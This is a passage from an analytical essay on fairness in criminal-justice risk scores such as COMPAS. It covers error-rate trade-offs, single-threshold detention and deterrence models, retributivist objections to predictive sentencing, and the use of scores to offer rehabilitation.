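Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are more hopeful about adjusting the scores. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had warned that fairness constraints reduce public safety, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai answer that this loss is estimated from arrests. If arrests are biased against Black people, a model that predicts arrests less accurately may be no worse at identifying who reoffends, and may even be better.

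They tested this on ProPublica's file of about 60,800 COMPAS score records. They built a series of models, from the most accurate to one that classed almost equal shares of Black and other people as low risk, a condition called demographic parity. Between those two, accuracy fell from 76.0 to 52.5 percent for Black people, a relative loss of 31 percent, and from 81.9 to 78.2 percent for everyone else, a relative loss of 4.5 percent. The article reports these relative losses, but its authors deny that they are a real harm to society.

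The percentages appear to measure agreement with COMPAS's own high or low label, not with rearrest. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note that this file does not show who reoffended. The same problem affects their claim that ordinary AI models worsen the bias in the data they learn from. Their model widened the racial gap by about a fifth, but it seems to have learned to predict the COMPAS label. If so, the result shows that a copy of COMPAS can exaggerate the gap in COMPAS's labels, which does not establish that COMPAS exaggerates the gap in arrests.

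For a test against rearrest, they turned to ProPublica's two-year file with Barenstein's correction, and they report results for 1,244 people. The coding of these tables is confusing. Earlier in the article "positive" means high risk, but here 359 of 621 Black people and 444 of 623 others are actual positives. If that meant a new arrest, the base rates would be 58 and 71 percent, far above Barenstein's and higher for the non-Black group. If it means no new arrest, they are 42 and 29 percent, close to his figures. So "positive" must mean low risk here, and the article's false positives are what the COMPAS debate calls false negatives. In the usual terms, the results are:

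| | Black, most accurate model | Black, parity model | Others, most accurate model | Others, parity model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as low risk | 403 of 621 | 607 of 621 | 541 of 623 | 614 of 623 |
| False positive rate | 18% | 0.6% | 6% | 0.2% |
| False negative rate | 41% | 95% | 69% | 96% |
| Correctly classified | 73% | 59% | 76% | 72% |

The parity model treats the groups equally by classifying almost everyone as low risk, which a court could do without a model. Mayson describes a similar result from the statistician Richard Berk, who adjusted juvenile justice data to equalise predictions of violent rearrest. His algorithm missed 92 percent of the white juveniles and 98 percent of the Black juveniles who were rearrested for violence. She adds that such misses would harm Black victims most, because most violence happens within racial groups.

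The parity model predicts rearrest less accurately, but it could predict reoffending more accurately if enough of the people arrested were innocent. It moves a net 204 Black people from high risk to low risk, of whom 143 had a new arrest and 61 did not. For the model to be no worse at predicting reoffending, at least 102 of the 204 must not have reoffended. Even if all 61 people without an arrest committed no crime, 41 of the 143 people with one, or 29 percent, would have to be innocent. Heavier policing does not make them innocent, because even if the police catch a larger share of Black drug users than of white ones, the people they catch have still used drugs.

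Cofone and Khern-am-nuai could make the better argument that courts should worry about violent crime and that most new arrests are for something else. On that view, many of the 143 people belong in the low-risk class. But the improvement would then come from changing the outcome being measured, and any model that flagged fewer people would also improve. ProPublica also compiled data on violent rearrests, so Cofone and Khern-am-nuai could have tested this directly.

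They concede that a constraint might correct too much or too little, and say that it does not reduce safety if it removes no more than the bias in the arrests. But their data contain scores and arrests, not crimes, so they cannot say how large that bias is. Bao and colleagues cite research showing that when labels are wrong more often for one group, enforcing a fairness condition can reduce both accuracy and fairness, measured against the true outcomes. The claim that the loss of safety is not real therefore remains unproven.

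A second experiment, which used equal error rates as the constraint, gives them better support. By their counts, the constrained model was right about rearrest for 76 percent of people, almost the same share as the unconstrained one. The racial gap in false positive rates fell from 17 to 5 percentage points, and the gap in false negative rates fell from 26 to 21. However, the number of people wrongly classed as high risk fell from 141 to 39, while the number of missed rearrests rose from 151 to 261. Whether this change makes the model worse depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. These counts call for some caution, because even the unconstrained models predicted rearrest much better than COMPAS itself, which is odd if they learned to imitate it.

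### What better data could settle

Better data could show how much of a gap in base rates comes from policing. Surveys of victims and confidential interviews about people's own offending include crimes that the police never hear about. Both have limits, and Fogliato and colleagues note that the interview studies mostly cover young people in a few places. In the example of the two groups with different policing, such data would show that both groups reoffend at 48 percent, so the impossibility theorem would no longer rule out a score that was calibrated to reoffending and had equal error rates.

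Even a perfect record of offending would not remove the conflict between fairness metrics if true offending rates differ between groups, because Chouldechova's identity holds for true base rates as well as recorded ones. A court with a complete list of past crimes still would not know who will commit the next one, or what the people it detained would have done if released. Judges who agreed on every number could still disagree about whether possessing drugs is the kind of reoffending that justifies holding someone in jail, and whether a risk that grew out of childhood abuse should count against the defendant.

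## Public safety and deterrence as aims

Courts can reduce crime by detaining people who would otherwise offend, or by giving everyone else a reason not to. Researchers have expressed each aim as a mathematical problem, and the solutions meet different fairness criteria. Preventing crime through detention leads to a single risk threshold for everyone, and usually to unequal error rates across groups, whereas deterrence can lead to equal error rates and different thresholds for different groups.

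### One threshold for everyone

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* models detention as a decision about bail. For each defendant, let Y equal 1 if the person would commit a violent crime if released and 0 if not. Let d equal 1 if the court detains the person and 0 if it does not. The constant c, between 0 and 1, is the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. The value of a detention rule is the average, over all defendants, of

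Y × d − c × d.

The court does not know Y. It has only p, the probability of a violent crime given what is in the defendant's file. Replacing Y with p gives

d × (p − c).

Detaining someone therefore adds p − c, which is a gain if the person's risk, p, is above c and a loss if it is below. The best rule detains everyone whose risk is above c and releases everyone else. The formula does not include race, so the threshold is the same for every group.

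If c is 0.2, the court thinks it worthwhile to detain up to five people to prevent one violent crime. If it instead detained white defendants above 10 percent and Black defendants above 20 percent, it would hold some white defendants with a risk of 12 percent while releasing some Black defendants with a risk of 18 percent. Releasing 100 of those white defendants and detaining 100 of those Black defendants would prevent six more violent crimes while keeping the same number of people in jail.

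A court might accept that loss to equalize false positive rates. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues prove that its best option is then to detain the riskiest people in each group, usually with a different threshold for each. Their proof swaps lower-risk detainees for higher-risk ones. Suppose a court detains 100 people with a risk of 10 percent and releases people from the same group with a risk of 40 percent. Releasing the 100 frees 90 who would not have offended. The court can then detain 150 people at 40 percent, of whom 90 would not have offended, so the false positive rate stays the same. The court now prevents 60 violent crimes instead of 10. It also detains 50 more people, but the swap is still worthwhile because one detention does less harm than one crime.

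Because of infra-marginality, a single threshold usually produces unequal predictive values as well as unequal error rates, so it does not meet Northpointe's criterion either. Calibration fits the safety aim better, but a calibrated score can still leave out relevant information, as the score based only on a defendant's district did. The safety aim calls for the most accurate estimate of each person's risk.

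### The cost in Broward County

To see what fairness constraints would cost, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues used 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data. They counted an arrest for violence within two years as a violent crime, and estimated risk with their own model instead of COMPAS. Every rule had to detain 30 percent of defendants, to match the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. They compared three constraints with a single threshold:

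| Constraint | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Same share of each race detained | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Same share of each race detained among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Requiring equal false positive rates for Black and white defendants, instead of using a single risk threshold, would increase violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7 percent. About one in seven of the people in jail would be there in place of someone more dangerous. However, the single threshold detained 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among people with no violent arrest, it detained 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants, an 18-point gap that equal false positive rates would close.

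That estimate is probably too high for bail. It assumes that detention prevents two years of violence, but pretrial detention ends with the case, and people who then go home can offend within the same two years. Racial gaps in arrest rates for violence could raise or lower the figure.

A county also has choices that the table leaves out. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues suggest collecting better data, raising the threshold for everyone, or placing risky defendants under community supervision instead of jailing them. Supervision would reduce the harm done by a mistaken prediction, though it would not make the predictions more accurate.

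### Putting a price on mistakes

Data cannot determine the threshold c, which, as in Long's model, reflects a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is. At c = 0.2, a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive. The range of estimates that Chouldechova cites implies thresholds from 28 percent down to about 6 percent. A defendant with a 15 percent risk would be released at the highest of these thresholds and detained at the lowest. A county that decides to detain 30 percent of defendants is still choosing a value of c. If it uses a single threshold, that value is the risk of the least dangerous person it detains.

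The model also treats every violent crime as equally bad and every detention as equally harmful. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues acknowledge that jailing the sole caretaker of young children arguably does more harm than jailing someone without children. They say that relaxing these assumptions would not change their formal results much, but it could change who goes to jail. The court would weigh each person's risk against the harm of detaining that person, so the caretaker would face a higher threshold. Long's case for a higher threshold for Black defendants has the same form. The argument for one threshold therefore depends on a premise about whose losses count, and how much, as well as on the aim of safety.

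Officials sometimes decide openly how much weight to give each kind of mistake. Berk and Elzarka (2019), in *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, built a tool from the records of 300,000 people arraigned in a large metropolitan area. The tool predicted no arrest, a non-violent arrest or a violent arrest, and the officials responsible for arraignments provisionally decided that all mistakes should count equally. With those weights, the tool missed about three-quarters of both the Black and the white people whom police later arrested for violence. Giving violent cases more weight would have identified more of them, but it would have broken the officials' rule and wrongly predicted violent arrests for more people.

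Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, express such judgements as a cost ratio, the number of false negatives divided by the number of false positives. If a tool makes 400 false negatives and 200 false positives, each false positive counts as much as two false negatives. They call it treatment equality when this ratio is the same in every group, and describe the ratio as a lever for achieving other kinds of fairness.

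Treatment equality resembles Hellman's error ratio parity but compares numbers of mistakes instead of rates. Like that measure, it is an imperfect guide to what a court values, because the ratio also depends on how many people in each group are high risk. Officials would do better to say how bad each kind of mistake is and work out the threshold from that.

### The added chance of punishment

In the detention model, a defendant's risk is a fixed fact that the court tries to estimate. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) instead models people who choose whether to offend, knowing how the court will treat them. A person gains ρ from committing a crime, or ω from a lawful alternative such as a job. A guilty verdict lowers the person's payoff by κ.

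The court sometimes convicts innocent people, so either choice carries some risk of punishment. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of offenders whom the court convicts, which is one minus the false negative rate. Let FPR be the share of innocent people whom it convicts. A person offends if

ρ − κ × TPR ≥ ω − κ × FPR,

which is the same as

(ρ − ω) / κ ≥ TPR − FPR.

The left side is the extra gain from crime divided by the penalty. The right side is how much offending raises the chance of punishment, which Jung and colleagues call the disincentive.

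Suppose a conviction costs a person the equivalent of $10,000, and the court convicts 70 percent of offenders and 10 percent of innocent people. Offending adds 60 percentage points to the chance of conviction, so a crime has to bring in at least $6,000 more than the lawful alternative to be worth committing. If a harsher court convicted 90 percent of offenders and 50 percent of innocent people, offending would add only 40 points, and $4,000 would be enough. The harsher court deters less because obeying the law gives people less protection from conviction.

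Crime rates can differ between groups because their members can differ in how much they stand to gain from crime and in what lawful work is open to them. But a larger disincentive doesn't increase crime in any group, so a court that wants to minimize crime should maximize TPR − FPR in each group.

The court decides based on a signal s, which sums up the evidence. In the basic model, the evidence depends on whether a person offended and not on the person's group. Convicting everyone with a particular signal raises the true positive rate by the share of offenders who produce that signal, and the false positive rate by the share of innocent people who do. The court should convict on a signal when the first share is at least as large as the second. This rule doesn't depend on either group's wages or temptations, so the same evidence threshold is best for both. The court then convicts the same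 share of offenders in each group and the same share of innocent people, so its error rates are equal across groups even though it aims only to reduce crime.

In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) give another explanation of why equal error rates suit deterrence. They study yes-or-no decisions when people's preferences do not depend on their group. Error rates must be equal if nobody is to wish, before the decision, that they belonged to another group. Predictive parity corresponds to nobody wishing this after the decision. A law meant to deter has to influence people before the decision, while they are still choosing what to do.

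### Why group crime rates weaken the incentive

Suppose the evidence comes in three strengths. The last two columns show how likely a person is to be guilty once the court also takes the group's crime rate into account:

| Evidence | Share of offenders | Share of innocent people | Chance of guilt if 20% of the group offend | Chance of guilt if 50% of the group offend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 70% | 7% | 22% |
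| Medium | 30% | 20% | 27% | 60% |
| Strong | 50% | 10% | 56% | 83% |

Medium and strong evidence are both more common among offenders than among innocent people, so the court that minimises crime convicts on either. It convicts 80 percent of offenders and 30 percent of innocent people, a difference of 50 percentage points.

A court could instead use the group's crime rate and convict whenever guilt is more likely than not. Nothing would change in the group where half the members offend. In the group where a fifth offend, medium evidence would no longer be enough, so the court would convict 50 percent of offenders and 10 percent of innocent people, and the difference between those rates would shrink to 40 points. In a group where 80 percent offend, even weak evidence would leave a 53 percent chance of guilt. The court would convict everyone, so the threat of conviction would give nobody a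 reason to obey the law. Jung and colleagues explain that a group's crime rate is useful for guessing who is guilty but is outside any one member's control. To the extent that the court relies on that rate, a person cannot earn better treatment by obeying the law.

The example also shows that deterrence conflicts with predictive parity. If the court convicts on medium or strong evidence in both groups, 73 percent of its convictions are correct in the group where half offend, but only 40 percent in the group where a fifth offend.

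Many people would object to a court that is wrong about most of those it convicts. Jung and colleagues give their court the single goal of reducing crime, so a wrongful conviction matters only because it weakens the incentive to obey the law. If the court also aimed to avoid wrongful convictions for their own sake, the best threshold of evidence for conviction could depend on how many people in each group are innocent, and equal error rates would not necessarily follow.

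Kaplow (2011), in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, studies rules of proof that deter harmful acts but also discourage useful ones. For example, a man on parole might turn down a night job because the police could mistake his trips home for criminal activity. Kaplow finds that the best rule differs sharply from the one in simpler models, such as Jung and colleagues', where people choose only whether to commit a harmful act.

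### Unequal policing and unequal evidence

The basic model also assumes that the court sees evidence about everyone. In an extension, Jung and colleagues let the police choose whom to investigate, with the aim of making as many successful searches as possible. The court's best rule still produces equal error rates among the people the police investigate, but the rates can differ between the groups as a whole. An audit of court records would miss this difference. For example, if the police investigate 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another, and the court convicts 30 percent of the innocent people it sees, it will convict 18 percent of all innocent people in the first group and 12 percent in the second.

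The result is weaker still when evidence is more reliable for one group than for the other, because the rule that minimises crime then need not equalise error rates, predictive values or even the disincentive. Jung and colleagues accept that groups are unlikely to be observed exactly equally, or to have equally good evidence, in practice. They suggest that officials treat unequal error rates as a sign that something may be wrong earlier in the process, and examine the policing and the evidence before adjusting the classifier.

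### From verdicts to forecasts

A larger difficulty is that the court in this model judges whether someone has already committed a crime, while a risk score predicts what someone will do. A false positive in the model is therefore a person who chose not to offend before the court looked at the evidence, while in the COMPAS dispute it is a person who had no new arrest in the two years after the score. A defendant's decision next year cannot change the score that a judge reads today, so it cannot change the chance of detention. Equalising the error rates ProPublica measured would therefore not give anyone at a bail hearing an extra reason to obey the law.

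The deterrence argument can be partly repaired, because someone who offends now will have a longer record, and so a higher score, at any later arrest. Expecting that higher score could deter people. But the relevant error rates would then compare people by what they did before the score rather than after it. Age is useful in the detention model because it is a good predictor, but people cannot choose their age, so using it can weaken the incentive just as using a group's crime rate does. People would also need some idea of how their conduct affects the score, which is difficult when the company keeps the formula secret.

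Kaplow (2024) likewise treats the regulation of future conduct separately from incentives for earlier behaviour. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, think models of this kind suit tax compliance and eligibility for benefits, where people can anticipate the decision and change what they do. They exclude behaviour that has already happened, such as a past criminal record. Within criminal justice, the deterrence model probably fits best when a parole officer uses a drug test or a curfew log to decide whether someone has broken a condition of release, because the person knew the rule in advance and the evidence is about their own conduct.

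Where behaviour responds to incentives, officials can sometimes remove the conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive values by making base rates equal. In Penn and Patty's method, officials first randomise some decisions so that error rates are equal, even if the evidence is better for one group. They then adjust the stakes, meaning how much a person gains from a favourable decision rather than an unfavourable one, until both groups obey the rule at the same rate, which makes predictive values equal too.

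In one example, 50 percent of one group and 16 percent of the other would obey without any incentive. If the decision has consequences only for the second group, that group's rate also rises to 50 percent. In a criminal court, this approach could mean longer sentences for people with worse lawful opportunities, which seems harder to defend than unequal error rates.

Equalising behaviour does not always require unequal stakes. In another example, some members of the disadvantaged group find it hard to obey, but a strong enough incentive, the same for everyone, gets 84 percent of each group to obey. In a third, equal stakes equalise behaviour only by discouraging people from obeying, and the share who obey falls to 16 percent in both groups. A county would need to know how each group responds to incentives to tell which case applied to it.

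Accuracy is also a risky goal when people change their behaviour in response to the classification rule. Penn (2025), in *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, shows that the most accurate rule can give the good outcome to the people who seem less likely to have behaved well. A court that cares about deterrence should therefore choose its rule by how much crime results rather than by how many people it classifies correctly.

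### Evidence that would bear on the choice

The detention model is the better guide to safety if people hardly change their behaviour in response to how courts classify them, but its estimates leave out an important effect if they change it a great deal. The deterrence model depends on the gap between how courts treat offenders and how they treat innocent people, so general evidence that punishment deters would not show which model is the better guide. A probation service could test the deterrence model by introducing a more reliable drug test in some offices before others and telling everyone on probation about the change. If the model is right, fewer people should use drugs where the gap has widened, even if the penalty and the number of people in custody stay the same. Researchers would also need to check that the test worked equally well for each group and that officers used it equally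 often.

Even a small deterrent effect could matter. Suppose released defendants commit a tenth of a county's violent crime. If their violent crime rose by 7 percent, the Broward estimate for equal false positive rates, the county's total would rise by 0.7 percent. A rule that deterred slightly more than that across the whole population would leave the county safer. But the rule would have to treat people better for obeying the law, and race-specific thresholds on a COMPAS score would not obviously do that.

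## Desert and rehabilitation as aims

Retributivists think courts should punish offenders for what they did, rather than to prevent what they might do next. On this view, people who commit crimes deserve punishment, and its severity must fit the seriousness of the offence, which depends on the harm done and how far the offender was to blame. Negative retributivists make the weaker claim that desert only limits punishment. They think a court must not punish the innocent, or punish the guilty more than they deserve, but it may punish the guilty less, and its reason for punishing may be something other than desert.

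In 2013 a Wisconsin court convicted Paul Zilly of stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail followed by supervision. The judge then saw Zilly's COMPAS results, called them about as bad as they could be, and gave him two years in state prison and three years of supervision. In *Does predictive sentencing make sense?*, Castro, Rubel and Schwartz (2024) conclude that no theory of punishment can justify lengthening a sentence because of a forecast.

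### Equal guilt and unequal risk

Suppose Adam and Ben commit equally serious burglaries and are equally to blame. A score puts Adam's risk of reoffending at 15 percent and Ben's at 60 percent. The score is calibrated and has equal error rates across racial groups. Most retributivists would still give Adam and Ben the same sentence, even if the score were statistically better, because the forecast concerns crimes that neither has committed.

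Castro and colleagues give the example of Hanlon, a driver whom the police catch speeding and who is likely to speed again. His future conduct does not make this drive more dangerous, and it does not show that he is more to blame. The tendency could come from a brain lesion he doesn't know about or from a habit of speeding whenever he thinks he can get away with it. If a lesion is the cause, he may deserve less punishment than other drivers.

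They also deny that longer sentences for high-risk people reduce crime enough to be worthwhile, citing David Roodman's 2017 review. Its best estimate was that additional imprisonment in the United States has no net effect on crime, partly because prison makes some people more likely to offend afterwards. This part of their case is weaker, because an average effect of zero could mean that holding the riskiest people reduces crime while holding the rest increases it, and risk scores are meant to distinguish between those groups.

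### Sabera's argument from individuality

Sabera (2025), in *Beyond "Fairness"*, argues that courts wrong people by punishing them on a forecast, even if the forecast is accurate and unbiased. Her argument has four premises:

1. People have a right to be treated as individuals, so the state may not punish them for anything beyond their own actions.
2. This right protects autonomy. Officials must treat people's past choices as their own, and must recognise that people can reflect on harmful inclinations and control them.
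3. Negative retributivism respects the right best, because it makes guilt a condition of punishment and keeps punishment in proportion to the offence.
4. Predictive punishment adds to a sentence because of what a person might do, and so disregards both proportion and the capacity to choose differently.

The account of autonomy comes from the philosopher Eidelson, who accepts statistical evidence about people when it reflects a person's own choices and leaves room for different choices later. A forecast based only on Ben's earlier burglaries might pass that test, so much of the argument depends on the third premise. Sabera supports it by comparing negative retributivism with deterrence theory, which she says would allow the state to punish an innocent person to discourage others. She sets other theories aside for lack of space.

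Negative retributivism also does not by itself rule out predictive sentences. If burglary deserves up to three years, a court that gives Adam one year and Ben three has punished neither of them beyond desert. Objecting to the difference requires a further principle, that equally guilty people should receive equal punishment. Many retributivists accept this principle, but it does not follow from a limit on punishment. Sabera herself says that negative retributivism leaves room for some forward-looking aims.

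Sabera's main opponent is the philosopher Renee Jorgensen, who understands the right as a claim to a fair share of the law's benefits and burdens. Jorgensen would allow predictions based on factors within a person's control, provided that the public can see and criticise those factors and that the person gains enough to outweigh any extra burden. Sabera replies that it is hard to isolate what a person controls. The COMPAS questionnaire covers how often people feel discouraged and whom they associate with, and their answers depend partly on where they grew up.

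Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, draws a more limited conclusion from the same difficulty. People have good reason to want punishment to depend on how they behave when they have real options and the knowledge and resources to pursue them. This is a strong reason to keep parental neglect, financial stress and domestic violence out of scores that affect punishment. It does not obviously rule out a score built only from free choices, though Sabera would still reject one.

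### Slobogin's ranges

In *Preventive Justice*, the legal scholar Slobogin (2021) tries to separate the roles of desert and risk in sentencing. The legislature would set a range of sentences for each crime based on desert. He suggests ten to thirty years for aggravated murder, three to ten for armed robbery, one to five for aggravated assault and one to three for burglary. A parole board of experts would then release each prisoner at the minimum unless a validated tool showed a high risk of violent crime.

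Under this scheme, Adam goes home after one year. Ben could stay for three if his 60 percent were a risk of violence. The difference could be seven years for two equally guilty armed robbers. The retributivists Andrew von Hirsch and Andrew Ashworth would allow sentences for the same crime to vary by only 5 to 10 percent, which is less than four months on a three-year sentence, and never for the sake of prevention.

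Slobogin defends wide sentencing ranges, arguing that nobody can say exactly what a crime deserves. In a study he ran with Lauren Brinkley-Rubinstein, the sentences people chose ranged from nothing to four years for stealing a pie, and from one day in custody to execution for a death caused by escaped pit bulls.

This disagreement has two possible explanations. One is that burglary deserves a definite sentence, but we do not know what it is. The right sentence would then be the same for Adam and Ben, so a court that gives Adam one year and Ben three must be wrong about at least one of them. The other is that there may be no exact answer, and any sentence within the range is, in the words of the criminologist Norval Morris, "not undeserved". Slobogin's argument depends on the second explanation, which a survey cannot establish. Even if that explanation is right, Ben can complain that the court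 treated him worse than someone no less guilty. Slobogin answers that parity should mean similar treatment for people with similar risk, which a strict retributivist would not accept.

Von Hirsch objects that nobody should be punished for a wrongful choice they have not made. Slobogin replies that risk factors are only evidence of a future choice, much as being near the scene of a crime is evidence of a past one. He applies this argument even to a Virginia tool that recommends prison for a man under 21 with one previous conviction. He argues that if the tool predicted well, the man would go to prison because his group is likely to choose crime rather than because he is young and male.

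The analogy fails at an important point. Trial evidence concerns a past act, and a jury that is only 60 percent sure the act happened must acquit, but a 60 percent forecast of a future act could keep Ben in prison for two more years.

Slobogin's scheme has a practical attraction that does not depend on the analogy. It would normally release prisoners at the minimum, and many would qualify. PATTERN, the tool for federal prisoners, initially rated 48 percent of its sample as low or minimum risk. Judges do not always act on such ratings when they are free to ignore them. A 2016 study found that Virginia judges imprisoned 42 percent of the people for whom the state's tool had recommended an alternative. A retributivist who thinks current sentences are too long could welcome the scheme's results while rejecting its reason for holding Ben.

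### Character as part of desert

Retributivists could also give up the assumption that desert depends only on the act. If desert also depends partly on character, and a high score is evidence of bad character, then Ben may deserve more punishment than Adam. Slobogin makes a version of this argument, pointing out that risk scores reflect many choices, about friends, work, drugs and whether to seek treatment, and that these choices help form a person's character.

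Castro and colleagues reply that a sentence based on character punishes people for what they are like rather than what they did. They say this may be moral punishment, but it is not legal punishment, which must respond to an offence. This reply will not be decisive for someone who believes that character affects how blameworthy an offence is.

The scores are a bigger problem. The COMPAS questionnaire includes questions about how old a person was when their parents separated, who raised them, and whether a parent was ever in jail or had a drug problem. Suppose Ben's score is high mainly because he grew up in foster care and his father went to prison, while Adam's is low because he had a stable home. The court can then learn very little about their characters from the difference between their scores.

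A more cautious version would use scores only to shorten sentences, so that nobody serves extra time because of a forecast. But if a defendant gets a year off for good character, the court has to know that his low risk reflects something he deserves credit for. Current tools do not separate the risk a person is responsible for from the risk that comes from circumstances, so this version fails for the same reason.

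### Judging a sentence without a right answer

Calibration and error rates compare a forecast with an outcome that officials can later record, however imperfectly, but nobody can observe what sentence a person deserved. Ryberg (2024), in *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (*Philosophy & Technology*), shows how serious this problem is for algorithms that recommend sentences, such as those Malaysia already uses for some crimes. He considers three standards for deciding which of two algorithms performs better.

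One way to choose between sentencing algorithms is to prefer the one whose sentences more often match those of human judges. But if a biased judge would give eight months where six was right, an algorithm that matches the judge will repeat the mistake. Another way is to prefer the algorithm whose sentences are closer to what the best theory of punishment requires. Ryberg accepts this in principle, but theorists disagree about which theory is best, and none of the leading theories specifies exactly how many months a burglar should serve.

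The last option is to prefer the more lenient algorithm, since many theorists of different schools think current sentences are too harsh. This works only if one algorithm is consistently more lenient. Suppose one recommends 3, 6 and 8 months for three offenders and the other recommends 4, 3 and 9, and all six sentences are too long. The second algorithm recommends one month less in total but longer sentences for two of the three. Ryberg knows of no retributivist theory that determines which is better.

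He does not discuss risk tools directly, although he thinks the argument may extend to them if judging them requires knowing the right sentence. The argument seems to affect Slobogin's proposal, which needs a defensible minimum and maximum sentence for every crime. It is less of a problem for the claim that Adam and Ben should serve the same time, since one can believe that without knowing how long they should serve. An auditor who had decided what counts as equal guilt could check whether equally guilty people of different races receive equal sentences, though those sentences could still all be too long.

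### Detention before trial

Defendants awaiting trial have not been convicted of the charges they face, so a negative retributivist would have to oppose detaining them if detention were punishment. US law treats pretrial detention as a preventive measure, and in United States v. Salerno (1987) the Supreme Court allowed courts to base it on risk. Chouldechova calls a higher bail amount a "penalty" but notes that it is not punitive in the legal sense. The complaint that a forecast makes punishment exceed desert therefore does not apply to bail hearings without modification.

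Sabera considers the objection that preventive detention can cause nearly as much suffering as punishment, although a conviction also brings stigma and a lasting record. She would allow such detention in rare cases of grave danger, if the suspicion arose from the person's own actions, because she thinks posing a grave danger can be a form of desert. This concession is risky because if being dangerous can make someone deserve detention before trial, it could also make a convicted person deserve a longer sentence.

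Her premise about autonomy is a better basis for an objection to detention. A court that jails Ben because of a forecast gives him no chance to choose differently, whatever the law calls the jailing. But this objection also rules out locking people up solely for a possible future harm, even a grave one. Sabera accepts that consequence, though many people who dislike risk scores would not.

Mayson argues that blame, a moral judgement about someone's past choices, can justify making them suffer, but an estimate of risk justifies only measures that prevent more harm than they cause. On this view, a court may sometimes detain a defendant before trial, but not if supervision would work as well, and it may not make the detention harsher than prevention requires.

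The same reasoning could apply to Ben's second and third years under Slobogin's scheme. Slobogin argues that after the minimum term the state must presume release, prefer community programmes, and offer treatment that could shorten confinement. He bases this on Jackson v. Indiana, a 1972 Supreme Court decision on the detention of people unfit for trial. If those two years are preventive detention rather than punishment, the limit on deserved punishment does not forbid them. The state would then have to explain why it may hold Ben but not someone equally dangerous who has never committed a crime.

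### When a high score brings help

Castro and colleagues do not object to using scores to decide what happens during a sentence. For example, Adam and Ben could serve the same time while Ben gets a place in cognitive behavioural therapy, which trains people to notice and change the thinking that leads them into crime. A retributivist can accept this as long as the therapy does not make Ben's punishment harsher than he deserves.

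Mayson would usually respond to risk with support, such as help with housing, training, medical treatment or getting back a driving licence. She would still allow restraint or detention for the few people who pose an acute threat. She argues that a higher false positive rate among Black defendants would be less of a concern if a high score led to support.

*Bring Your Own Prompts*, a paper on testing language models for bias, gives a rule for such cases, which it takes from earlier work by Saleiro and colleagues. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) recommends checking wrongful selections when selection harms people and wrongful omissions when it helps them. In each case it counts the mistakes in two ways, as a share of people with the same outcome and as a share of people with the same label. Suppose Broward County gave everyone with a COMPAS score above 4 either a month in jail or a month on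 a training course. ProPublica's counts give these results:

| Use of a high score | Possible complaint | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jail | Share of people with no new arrest who were jailed | 45% | 23% |
| Jail | Share of people jailed who had no new arrest | 37% | 41% |
| Training | Share of people with a new arrest who got no training | 28% | 48% |
| Training | Share of people without training who had a new arrest | 35% | 29% |

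If a high score leads to training instead of jail, the white defendants who were arrested again have the complaint about error rates, because the county failed to flag nearly half of them and they would miss the training. Black defendants with no new arrest would spend an average of 6.4 extra days on the course instead of in jail.

But under each use, the other group does worse when mistakes are counted among people with the same label. Among defendants left out of the training, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to be arrested again. Barenstein's correction changes some of the percentages but not which group does worse in any row. An auditor who knows whether a score helps or harms people therefore knows which mistakes to look for, but Northpointe and ProPublica could still disagree about the denominator.

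Applying ProPublica's test unchanged would have a perverse result when a high score brings a benefit. Long points out that equalising false positive rates can then mean raising the threshold for Black defendants and helping fewer of them. In Broward County, lowering the Black false positive rate to the white rate would take training away from about 380 Black defendants who were not rearrested, and from others who were.

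When risk scores are used to offer help, Grant's complaint about people who cannot show that they are low risk also shifts to a different group. A woman who would never reoffend but has no steady job gets an offer of help she may not need. The person with a grievance is someone who is likely to reoffend but may not be offered help because a steady job hides the risk.

### Whether the help is a benefit

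Whether a false positive benefits anyone depends on the programme. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) suggests that mentoring or job preparation can help even people who are unlikely to be arrested again, and that unnecessary support does less harm than unnecessary control if it is welcome and not too restrictive. Castro and colleagues cite research in which high-risk people who completed cognitive behavioural programmes reoffended at half the rate of those who did not take part. People who finish a programme may be more motivated to begin with, so the programme may not account for the whole difference. Castro and colleagues also cite evidence that treatment can make low-risk people more likely to reoffend.

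That last finding applies to low-risk people whom the tool overrates, not to all false positives. If Ben's true risk is 60 percent and he happens not to reoffend, he counts as a false positive although he was never low risk. Because treatment may harm people like Adam if the tool overrates them, a county that offers help still has a reason to want accurate scores.

In some programmes, people who are false positives receive nothing. *Case Study* (2020) describes a plan to reduce repeat misdemeanours by preparing tailored recommendations for social services. Staff would use a recommendation only if the person faced a new case, so a false positive would waste staff time without helping or harming anyone. Staff could prepare recommendations for only a small fraction of the people who would face new cases. If 1,000 people will face new cases and staff can prepare 150 recommendations, at least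 85 percent of those people will miss out, even with a perfect tool. Equal false negative rates would then mean reaching the same small share of these people in each group.

Programmes meant to help people can also become a way to control them. Mayson describes focused deterrence, a policing strategy that is supposed to offer social support to people at high risk of involvement in violence while threatening them with heavier punishment for even small offences. She says the support tends to disappear in practice. If people on such a programme face punishment they would otherwise have avoided, the false positive rate matters again for the reason ProPublica gave.

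A successful rehabilitation programme makes a risk score harder to audit. If therapy stops a high-scoring person from reoffending, that person will have a high score and no new arrest on record, which looks like a false positive. The score could then appear to produce more false positives for a group that receives more effective help. To tell successes from errors, a county would need to know what happens to similar people without the therapy. If it has too few places for everyone, it could find out by allocating some of them by lottery.

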